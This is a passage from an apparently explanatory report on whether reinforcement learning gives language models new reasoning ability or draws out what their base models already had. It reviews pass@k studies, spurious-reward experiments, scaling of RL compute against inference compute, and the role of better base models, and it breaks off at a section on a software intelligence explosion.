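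The trained models scored higher with one attempt per question, but the base models passed them once the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models with especially strong AIME results, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but eventually fell behind them.

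Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The four problems that only the base model solved are weak evidence by themselves, since four flips of a fair coin would all favor the base model one time in sixteen, but the other benchmarks showed the same pattern. In one block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

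Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained model's solutions would be unusual for the base model. They used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the more typical of the base model's own answers. The researchers conclude that the base model could already have written these answers. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an average can hide a rare but decisive step. One token that the base model would produce once in a million times raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only 1.4%.

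More training made the narrowing worse. In this experiment the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
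| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Overfitting probably explains much of this. Each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had seen every training problem about 29 times. After step 150, its single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems. Most of the loss in pass@256 also came after step 150. Up to then, the model had gained 15 points in single-attempt score and lost less than one point in pass@256, which is close to pure elicitation. A developer with many more problems could presumably keep raising the single-attempt score for longer before losing much pass@256.

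The trained model may also fall behind at large k because reinforcement learning makes its answers more alike. Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. This helped slightly, but it still fell behind. Changing the algorithm also made little difference. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, ended within about 4 points of each other at one attempt and within 3 at 256.

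By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained by distillation on R1's answers, scored well above its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. So the test can detect ability that a base model lacks. But it doesn't show how much of that ability R1 gained from reinforcement learning and how much was already in R1's own base, V3-Base, which has almost a hundred times as many parameters as the 7B model.

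### Lucky guesses

At large k, a model can get credit for a wrong argument that happens to end in the right number. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Guessing favours the model with more varied answers, which is usually the base model.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the models' solutions were sound. Among the school word problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. On the hardest of the remaining problems, the base model produced a sound solution for 5 of 6, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

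What counts as sound is debatable, though. In one of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, which is 100 too low. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the errors cancel and it reaches the right answer, 73. The method is fine, but a strict grader would not pass the solution.

Wen and colleagues proposed counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Invisible Leash?* that reinforcement learning looks better on this measure, with clearer signs that it encourages correct reasoning. However, guessing can't fully explain why base models overtook trained ones, because they also did so in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

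### Short runs, and the case of ProRL

Yue and colleagues stopped their runs at 450 steps, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400, and they leave open whether much longer training would eventually take a model beyond its base model's abilities. The main evidence that it can comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project by NVIDIA researchers. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and used GRPO with several additions to keep the model exploring during a long run. One was a KL penalty with a reference copy that they replaced from time to time. They concluded that the training expanded what the model could solve, most visibly on computer-generated reasoning puzzles that the starting model did poorly on.

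Wu and colleagues retested ProRL with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per problem in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. Four of the seven authors had also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad. Of 3,404 problems, the starting model and the trained model both solved 2,388 at least once, and neither solved 793. The trained model solved 48 that the starting model didn't, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model did. The other models they tested, with up to 14 billion parameters, also lost more problems than they gained, although the numbers were mostly small.

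Some of the comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear. On AIME 2024, the starting model reached 93.3% at k = 8,192, against 83.3% for ProRL. But 8,192 blind guesses would almost certainly include any given AIME answer, so the score at that k mostly reflects how varied a model's answers are. The starting model had also learned from R1, so reinforcement learning had less to add than it would have with a raw base model.

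However, ProRL solved problems that the starting model practically never did on some puzzles, such as colouring a graph with 20 nodes and a one-dimensional version of the ARC puzzles. NVIDIA's researchers seem to have been right that long training can add ability on some tasks, but wrong if they meant that it does so in general.

Model size is harder to account for. The largest model in the comparisons above has 32 billion parameters, and V3-Base has about 20 times as many. DeepSeek had found that small models gained much less from reinforcement learning, so a result on a 7-billion-parameter model may not hold for V3-Base. Greater size could make training add more ability or less, because a larger base model succeeds often enough to learn from harder problems but also solves more of them at large k before training. The most relevant test for R1-Zero would be to give V3-Base several hundred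 attempts at each problem.

### A curriculum with some help from a teacher

GRPO learns nothing about correctness from a group in which every attempt fails, so problems just beyond a model's reach are the ones it can't learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this in three steps:

1. Sample 256 attempts at each training problem to find those that the model solves rarely or never.
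2. Fine-tune the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems.
3. Run ordinary GRPO on a range of difficulty that includes the hard problems but leaves enough solvable ones to learn from.

They repeated the cycle three times on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas with ordinary reinforcement learning it fell by half a point. The new models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, but failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

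Because of the second step, this result is not evidence about reinforcement learning alone. Distillation can raise pass@k by itself, and the comparison includes no model trained on the worked solutions without reinforcement learning. A hundred or so examples is far fewer than the 800,000 that DeepSeek used for its distilled models, but it may be enough to introduce a new method.

The starting scores raise more serious doubts. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, was distilled from the updated R1, but in these tests it solves 0% of AIME 2024 in single attempts and 15% of MATH-500. DeepSeek's older, smaller distilled model scored 55.5% on the same AIME. Most likely, a limit on answer length cut the model off before it finished, though Cai and colleagues do not state the limit. If so, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish in time. In the same experiments, ordinary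 reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, which also suggests that the starting model was performing far below its best.

The paper's tables also disagree in places. For one model on AIME 2024, pass@256 after the curriculum is 60% in one table and 50% in another. With the lower value wherever the tables disagree, the average gain would be about 8 points. The result is a promising sign that a small amount of outside help can raise the limit on what a model can solve, but someone should repeat the experiment with a generous length limit before anyone relies on it.

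### When reinforcement learning alone adds ability

Nobody outside the companies that made Qwen and Llama knows exactly what was in their pretraining data, so if RL doesn't expand what a model can do in ordinary mathematics, the reason could be that pretraining had already covered it all. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by making all the training data themselves. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. Each problem is a network of quantities that depend on one another, and its difficulty is the number of operations needed to reach the answer. An attempt counts as correct only if every step and the final number are right, which all but rules out lucky guesses.

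Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO on problems from different difficulty ranges and measured pass@128.

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. This is the pattern that Yue and colleagues had found.
- On problems with 11 to 20 operations, pass@128 improved by up to 42 points when the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations. The base model could solve these only occasionally.
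- When the training problems were much too hard or already familiar, these gains vanished.

Reinforcement learning alone can therefore add ability, as measured by pass@k, if pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are just beyond what the model does reliably. The models learned to chain familiar operations into longer arguments than any they had seen.

A second experiment tested whether the operations themselves have to be familiar. Zhang and colleagues put the same kind of problem in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, and varied how often that setting appeared in pretraining. When it made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning could not extend the skill to it. At 1%, reinforcement learning extended the skill even to problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two.

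They also gave the models mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations and compared it with reinforcement learning at the same total compute. On problems in that range, using mostly mid-training and a little reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt scores. On the hardest problems, a little mid-training followed by a lot of reinforcement learning worked better, and the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. This adds to the concern that undisclosed mid-training may explain some of the gains attributed to reinforcement learning on a fixed base model.

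These models are thousands of times smaller than V3-Base and were trained only on arithmetic stories, so the result may not hold for large models. It still explains the conflicting findings better than anything else so far. Web text covers school and contest mathematics heavily, and reinforcement learning on those subjects mostly draws out ability the base model already had. ProRL's exceptions to this pattern were odd puzzles that few web pages discuss.

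### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Some experiments seem to show that the reward hardly matters, which would almost certainly mean that training draws out ability the base model already had. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

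| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The single-problem method comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), which reports that training on one example can match training on thousands and concludes that the reasoning ability was already in the base model. One problem can't teach much mathematics, but the model writes many different attempts at it, and training on them can strengthen general habits such as working in steps and finishing with a clear answer.

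The effect of random rewards is harder to explain, because they push each attempt up as often as down. In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues point to the clip in GRPO's objective, whose upper limit Mistral had raised to help rare tokens. A token with a 90% probability can't reach a limit of 1.2 times that probability, because it hits 100% at 1.11 times. Upward pushes therefore stop early for rare tokens but not for common ones, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

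One such habit that helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code to work through a problem, even though it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, even with spurious rewards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. If every answer had used code at the same accuracy, the score would have risen by 11.5 points to 60.9%. So the switch to code explains at most about half of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards, unless the code also got better.

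Some of the remainder may reflect a poor starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same project, describes a prompt unrelated to the task that raises the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. That is two-thirds of the gain from training with correct answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that Qwen-Math's starting score can shift substantially with the format of the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat its own base model prompted with a few worked examples, since adding examples requires no training.

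### Why results on Qwen don't generalise

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3. Most of these models stayed about the same or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards, and the OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards. Training on a single example also failed on most models outside the Qwen family.

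Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably been trained on many of the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites an experiment in which researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen retrieve stored answers rather than solve the problems.

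Results on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, fit the contamination account. Spurious and other weak rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better. But contamination may not be the full explanation either. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open and also cites work that found gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family and calculated that the clipping effect is too small to produce them.

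*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a way to reconcile some of these results. It applies both correct and random rewards to checkpoints from different stages of one model's training. Early checkpoints barely improve with either. Later ones improve only with correct rewards, and during mid-training some runs with random rewards also reach high accuracy. A model that improves with random rewards seems to have the skill already, while one that needs correct rewards seems to have the component skills but can't yet combine them. By this standard, the Qwen-Math models are an extreme case and a poor basis for judging reinforcement learning in general.

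Contamination also affects the pass@k results. If a base model has memorised an answer, that answer is likely to appear at least once in 256 attempts, which makes the model's coverage look better than it should. But Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross with Llama 3.1 as well, and on programming problems from August 2024 to January 2025, so contamination can't explain the whole pattern.

Spurious effects are a minor concern for the main fixed-base gains. Magistral Medium gained 44 points on AIME 2025, about ten times as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from spurious rewards, and R1's lead over V3 was larger on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. Those gains needed correct rewards. They could still be elicitation, because correct rewards are also the most efficient way to find out which of a model's existing behaviors work.

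### A bounded gain can still be large

Reinforcement learning has probably improved small open models on contest mathematics mostly by drawing out ability the base models already had. The same is perhaps 65% likely to be true of R1-Zero, whose base model had seen a great deal of mathematics. It is much less clear whether this holds for tasks such as using tools over many steps, which have few examples in pretraining text.

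The gains would be real even if training only drew out abilities the base model already had. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time needs 50 attempts on average to solve it once, and then someone has to recognise the correct answer. Tests can do that in programming, but most other work has no equivalent, so a correct answer among 49 wrong ones is of little use. Majority voting doesn't solve this for the base model either, as Mistral's comparison showed, because the correct answer is rare.

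On the Omni-MATH test problems, the best of the six algorithms brought Qwen2.5-7B to 28.1% in single attempts, while the untrained model solved 69.1% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Better elicitation alone could therefore in principle more than double the trained model's score.

On long tasks, elicitation and new ability become harder to tell apart. Suppose a task takes ten steps in a row, and training raises the success rate of each step from 50% to 95%. The base model could already do each step, but the chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.1% to 60%. Even with 256 attempts, the base model would have only a 22% chance of completing it at least once. A pass@k test would therefore show elicitation on the single steps but new ability on the whole task, and the whole-task result matters more to anyone who wants the task done.

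If the ceiling is real, though, it limits what more training on the same problems can achieve. To get further, the model would need a better base, mid-training or a stronger teacher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it might also get further if it were retested regularly and given harder problems as it improved, so that tasks once out of reach became ones it could occasionally solve. In their small models, one round of such training extended the range from 10 operations towards 20. No one knows how many rounds a large model could go through before it ran out of useful problems.

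## How the gains grow with training compute and thinking time

When OpenAI and DeepSeek trained their first reasoning models, reinforcement learning (RL) was a small part of the cost of a model, so they could raise RL compute tenfold without spending much more in total. Whether developers can repeat the gains of 2024 and 2025 on a fixed base model depends on how much each further tenfold increase improves the model and how many more increases they can afford. The share of the improvement that came from longer answers also matters, because developers pay for training once but pay for thinking time with every question.

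### Reading the slopes of OpenAI's plots

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford tries to separate the two causes. His main evidence is the pair of AIME plots in the o1 announcement, one for RL compute and one for inference compute. The logarithmic compute axes have no numbers, but another version of the figure shows that each covers a factor of about 100.

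Over that range, more inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. More RL compute raises it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase, which is about half as much. By this reading, matching the 60-point gain from 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. Similarly, ten times more RL compute raises accuracy about as much as three times more inference compute.

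Neither line can stay straight all the way to 100%, and Ord presumes that both are the middle part of an S-shaped curve. The slope for reinforcement learning is still half the slope for inference on a log-odds scale, which turns a logistic S-curve into a straight line. Each tenfold increase adds 0.69 for reinforcement learning and 1.39 for inference.

A plot from the o3 launch shows nearly the same slope over a longer range. Accuracy on AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 1,000-fold over o1's training and another tenfold over o3's, a gain of 15.5 points per tenfold increase. OpenAI's comparison of the finished models also fits, since o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the inference compute. Ord finds a similar threefold saving between o3 and GPT-5, but this is not an independent test because OpenAI has not disclosed how much more reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

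The RL line may even overstate the effect of training alone. Answers tend to get longer during reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero's did, so part of the rise probably comes from longer thinking. When Ord compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its likely predecessor at equal answer length, the newer model is only slightly better, and most of its advantage comes from answers about 30 times longer. Epoch AI, whose data he uses, had attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer answers. On either estimate, the older model could not have made good use of answers that long, so the split is more useful to a developer for predicting future costs than for explaining the gain.

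### How firm the factor of 10,000 is

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence is thin. The slopes come from a few points on plots with missing labels, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Small errors in the slopes change the factor a great deal. It would be 1,000 if the RL line were two-thirds as steep as the inference line instead of half as steep, and 100 if the lines were equally steep.

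A better training method could also have made the RL line steeper since o1. Epoch AI points to ScaleRL, a recipe from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), whose performance improves more than twice as fast as GRPO's with each tenfold increase in compute. Doubling OpenAI's slope would remove the disadvantage that Ord found. The ScaleRL experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so they don't show that OpenAI achieved this. But OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient until it became a larger part of the budget.

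An exchange rate between training and thinking also exists only for tasks that a model can solve by thinking longer. For those tasks, Epoch AI agrees that thinking longer often takes less compute than training more. However, it argues that reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of thinking, including many of METR's long software tasks.

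A separate disagreement is whether longer answers will stay expensive. Ord stresses that developers pay for them on every use. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs overall fall five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, an answer that costs 30 times as much as its predecessor would fall to the old price in one and a half to two years. The real trend may be slower, because small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

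Reinforcement learning often lengthens answers, but it can also shorten them. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta describes training a reasoning model with a penalty on thinking time. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again as its scores rose further.

Ord also estimates how much more RL compute it would take to match the gain from a full GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, by reinforcement learning alone. Each generation used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. He cites two earlier estimates that this is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference compute, then doubles the number of tenfold increases from three to six, which gives 1,000,000 times more RL compute. This number is much less reliable than the factor of 10,000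 because it combines several rough conversions, one of them from research on board games.

It is perhaps 85% likely that a tenfold increase in RL compute improved o1's and o3's contest mathematics results less than a tenfold increase in inference compute did. The factor of 10,000 is a rough estimate based on how OpenAI trained its models in 2024 and early 2025, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten for later models.

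### How long the cheap growth could last

Poor returns on reinforcement learning compute mattered little while it was a small share of training compute. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. A tenfold increase then raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining amount, or by about 9%. If that improves the model as much as tripling the length of every answer would, it is well worth doing for a company with many users. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining amount, a 5.5-fold increase.

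In May 2025, Epoch AI used this arithmetic to forecast that growth in RL compute could slow within about a year, and that progress in reasoning models might slow with it. OpenAI had increased RL compute about tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out about four months apart. If developers kept multiplying RL compute by ten every few months, it would soon reach the scale of total training compute. It could then grow no faster than the total, which was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI also named other possible limits, such as a shortage of suitable problems and the cost of the experiments needed to find a good training recipe.

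DeepSeek's costs show how quickly such growth can run out. The company spent about $6 million on the base model and $294,000 on R1's post-training, so post-training spending could grow about 20-fold before the two were equal. At a tenfold increase every four months, that would take just over five months. This is an illustration, not an estimate for any company, because OpenAI's budgets are secret, the four-month pace comes from a single pair of releases, and the total budget would grow in the meantime.

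Other starting points give different answers, but none gives much more time.

| Reinforcement learning compared with | Factor left | Time at tenfold growth every four months |
|---|---|---|
| R1's base model, using DeepSeek's own costs | 20 | 5 months |
| R1's base model, using Epoch AI's estimate for R1 | 5 | 3 months |
| The largest training runs of early 2025, using Epoch AI's estimate for R1 | 170 | 9 months |

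The estimate in the last two rows is older than DeepSeek's figures. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining. It also estimated that the largest training runs of the time used over 10^26 arithmetic operations, compared with 6 × 10^23 for R1's reinforcement learning. At tenfold growth every four months, or 1,000-fold a year, even that 170-fold gap would close within a year.

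At fourfold growth a year, by contrast, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If a developer already used as much compute for reinforcement learning (RL) as for pretraining, repeating the 10,000-fold increase in the o3 plot would require about 5,000 times its current total compute, which would take a little over six years at that rate. More RL compute alone therefore can't repeat the gains of 2024 and 2025 at the same speed.

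Spending on reinforcement learning also reaches the level of pretraining before the amount of arithmetic does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, where most of the work is generating text. A dollar therefore buys roughly half as much arithmetic in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. Comparisons that mix dollars, GPU-hours and operations can easily be off by a factor of two.

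### What happened to the forecast

In July 2025, xAI's launch video for Grok 4 included a chart that, as Ord reads it, shows the company using about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November, he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, gave a clearer statement in February 2026. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for Composer 1, released a few months earlier, on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining had. This is the company's own claim, and post-training can include more than reinforcement learning. It is still good evidence that a developer can use more compute for post-training than for pretraining and find the result worth releasing.

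So Epoch AI was right that RL compute would catch up by about 2026, at least for some developers. Its prediction that growth would then slow is much harder to check. Checking it would take the RL budgets of two successive models trained after that point, and the leading companies don't publish them. The limit of fourfold growth a year may also have been too low for these companies. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that revenue and funding had let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world as a whole, and it expected this to continue through the year.

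The same article still described the growth in capabilities as rapid, so any slowdown in the growth of RL compute had not yet caused an obvious slowdown in progress. This is consistent with the forecast, which allowed for better algorithms and data to keep progress going. New base models could have the same effect. Epoch AI expects the next limit to be the supply of chips. Once a few companies use a much larger share of the world's AI compute, they can't keep expanding faster than chip production.

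### Curves with a ceiling

The amount of compute that developers can afford matters less if reinforcement learning stops helping before they reach it. Khatri and colleagues studied this in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems. They fitted this curve to the share of attempts that succeed:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

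Here C is the RL compute, R₀ is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a hypothetical run has a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, C_mid at 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 1. The score is 40% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 47% after 4,000, 52% after 8,000 and 56% after 16,000, so each doubling adds less than the one before. With B = 2, the score reaches 52% after 4,000 GPU-hours and 59% after 16,000, but the ceiling is still 60%.

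The fitted curves predicted the later part of stable runs well. In the largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. Across three repeats of a smaller run, the estimated ceiling had an error of about 2 percentage points.

A developer can therefore test a recipe on a short run before paying for a long one. This is useful because the method that is ahead early in training often plateaus at a lower level. The next table shows how some of the choices affected the curve.

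| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Raised from 52% to 61% | Not the main effect |
| A different training objective (CISPO or GSPO) | Raised by a large margin | Faster with CISPO |
| Longer answers during training (32,000 tokens, up from 14,000) | Raised | Slower at first |
| More attempts in each update | Raised | Slower at first |
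| A larger model | Raised by a large margin | Faster |
| Generating new attempts while training continues | Little or none | Much faster |
| How to scale the advantages | Little or none | Little |
| More attempts per question, with fewer questions | None | None |

Arithmetic precision has a surprisingly large effect. Developers usually run one program to generate attempts and another to train on them, and rounding makes the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. GRPO and similar algorithms depend on the ratio of those probabilities, so small errors can distort every update.

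ScaleRL combines the best options. When Khatri and colleagues reversed its choices one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each, most versions ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they reached it. Even the version with the old training objective ended about as high. Several of the fixes seem to solve overlapping problems, so removing one while keeping the others does little harm.

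The ceiling in these curves is specific to the combination of model, problems and training recipe. A plateau may reflect a flaw in the training rather than the limit of what reinforcement learning can draw out of the base model. A change in rounding, for example, moved the estimated ceiling by 9 points with the same base model. The scores also come from held-out problems in the same collection as the training problems, which the model went through many times. New kinds of problems might raise the ceiling.

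Short runs may not show a ceiling. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. Over the first 200 steps, a straight line on a logarithmic axis and an S-shaped curve fitted both runs almost equally well. The researchers then extended both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. OpenAI's straight lines for o1 and o3 therefore give little information about how much further the models' performance could have risen.

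### A better base model makes reinforcement learning work better

Larger models gain more from the same RL compute, though the advantage shrinks with size. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They found that the failure rate L falls roughly as a power of compute:

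log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) is how fast the model learns. A model of size N₀ learns at half the maximum rate K_max, and a model three times as large learns at three-quarters of it. Curves fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's results well, and the same formula fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Beyond 32 billion parameters, extra size added much less to how fast the model learned. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed the largest one because each of its training steps took less compute.

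The formula allows scores to keep rising until they are perfect, so it should not be extrapolated far beyond the measured range. Tan and colleagues also found that repeating each problem up to 25 times did little harm, while 100 repetitions led to overfitting. Reusing problems can therefore make up for a shortage of them, but only up to a point.

These experiments compare finished base models, so they can't separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both in chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written in chess moves. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on puzzles to models of four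 sizes, starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining.

Models that learned to predict human moves better during pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and performed better after a given amount of it. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text showed the same pattern.

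Shen and colleagues then asked how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because a weak model learns little from reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget, and went from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters. Those percentages won't carry over to a large language model, but the pattern probably will. It also gives a reason to expect the rapid growth of RL compute in 2024 and 2025, when base models were already strong and reinforcement learning was still a small part of total compute.

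In the larger chess models, however, reinforcement learning hardly raised pass@16 and sometimes lowered it, so more pretraining was often the better use of compute for pass@16. Yue and colleagues had found something similar for mathematics. The chess result suggests that developers who want to widen the range of problems a model can solve at all should improve the base model.

### The return to new base models

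GPT-5, released in August 2025, seems to come from the period when improving a model took less compute through reinforcement learning than through more pretraining. Edelman, Denain and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller model, though OpenAI has published neither figure. If they are right, GPT-5 would fit the argument that reinforcement learning could be expanded easily because it started from so little compute. A smaller model also needs less compute to generate text, both during reinforcement learning and when serving users. But a company can make this switch only once, because when post-training already takes a large share of the compute, expanding it further makes the total grow again.

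By early 2026, at least two developers were putting more work into the base model. Cursor had just scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold on one pretrained model, but it built Composer 2 on a different one, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor says it first continued pretraining the model on code-heavy data, then applied reinforcement learning in realistic coding sessions. It found that lower pretraining loss reliably led to a better model after reinforcement learning, much as Shen and colleagues had found in chess.

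Meta also rebuilt its pretraining. Based on a scaling law fitted to a series of small models, Meta says it can now match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. It also says that Muse Spark is significantly more efficient than the leading base models it could compare it with, which presumably excludes those that rivals keep private. Meta is now developing models larger than Muse Spark, and according to Fortune (2026), it uses each generation to test the methods for the next.

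These decisions suggest that both companies expected a better base model to be worth more than further reinforcement learning on the old one. Both still did a great deal of reinforcement learning after the new pretraining, so the decisions don't show that it had stopped working. Muse Spark's accuracy on problems outside the training set was still rising smoothly with RL compute. Meta also reports that pass@16 rose along with pass@1, and takes this as a sign that the answers stayed diverse. But the pass@16 result is for the training problems, and in earlier studies base models often caught up with their RL-trained versions only when given more than 16 attempts.

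A company may also replace its base model for other reasons. Muse Spark, for example, handles images as well as text, and newer training data gives a model more recent knowledge. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose less about the base models they start from, so Meta and Cursor may not be typical of the companies with the strongest models.

Another gain as large as the one from GPT-4o to o3 would probably (about 80% likely) need a better base model or a substantially better training recipe, not just more RL compute on the same base. Both can take a long time to develop. Meta spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, while R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about eight days, though much of the nine months presumably went into research rather than training Muse Spark itself.

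## What the gains imply for a feedback loop without new pretraining

The time needed to train each new model would slow a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without more hardware. Reinforcement learning on an existing base model could remove much of that delay.

### Davidson's estimate of the delay

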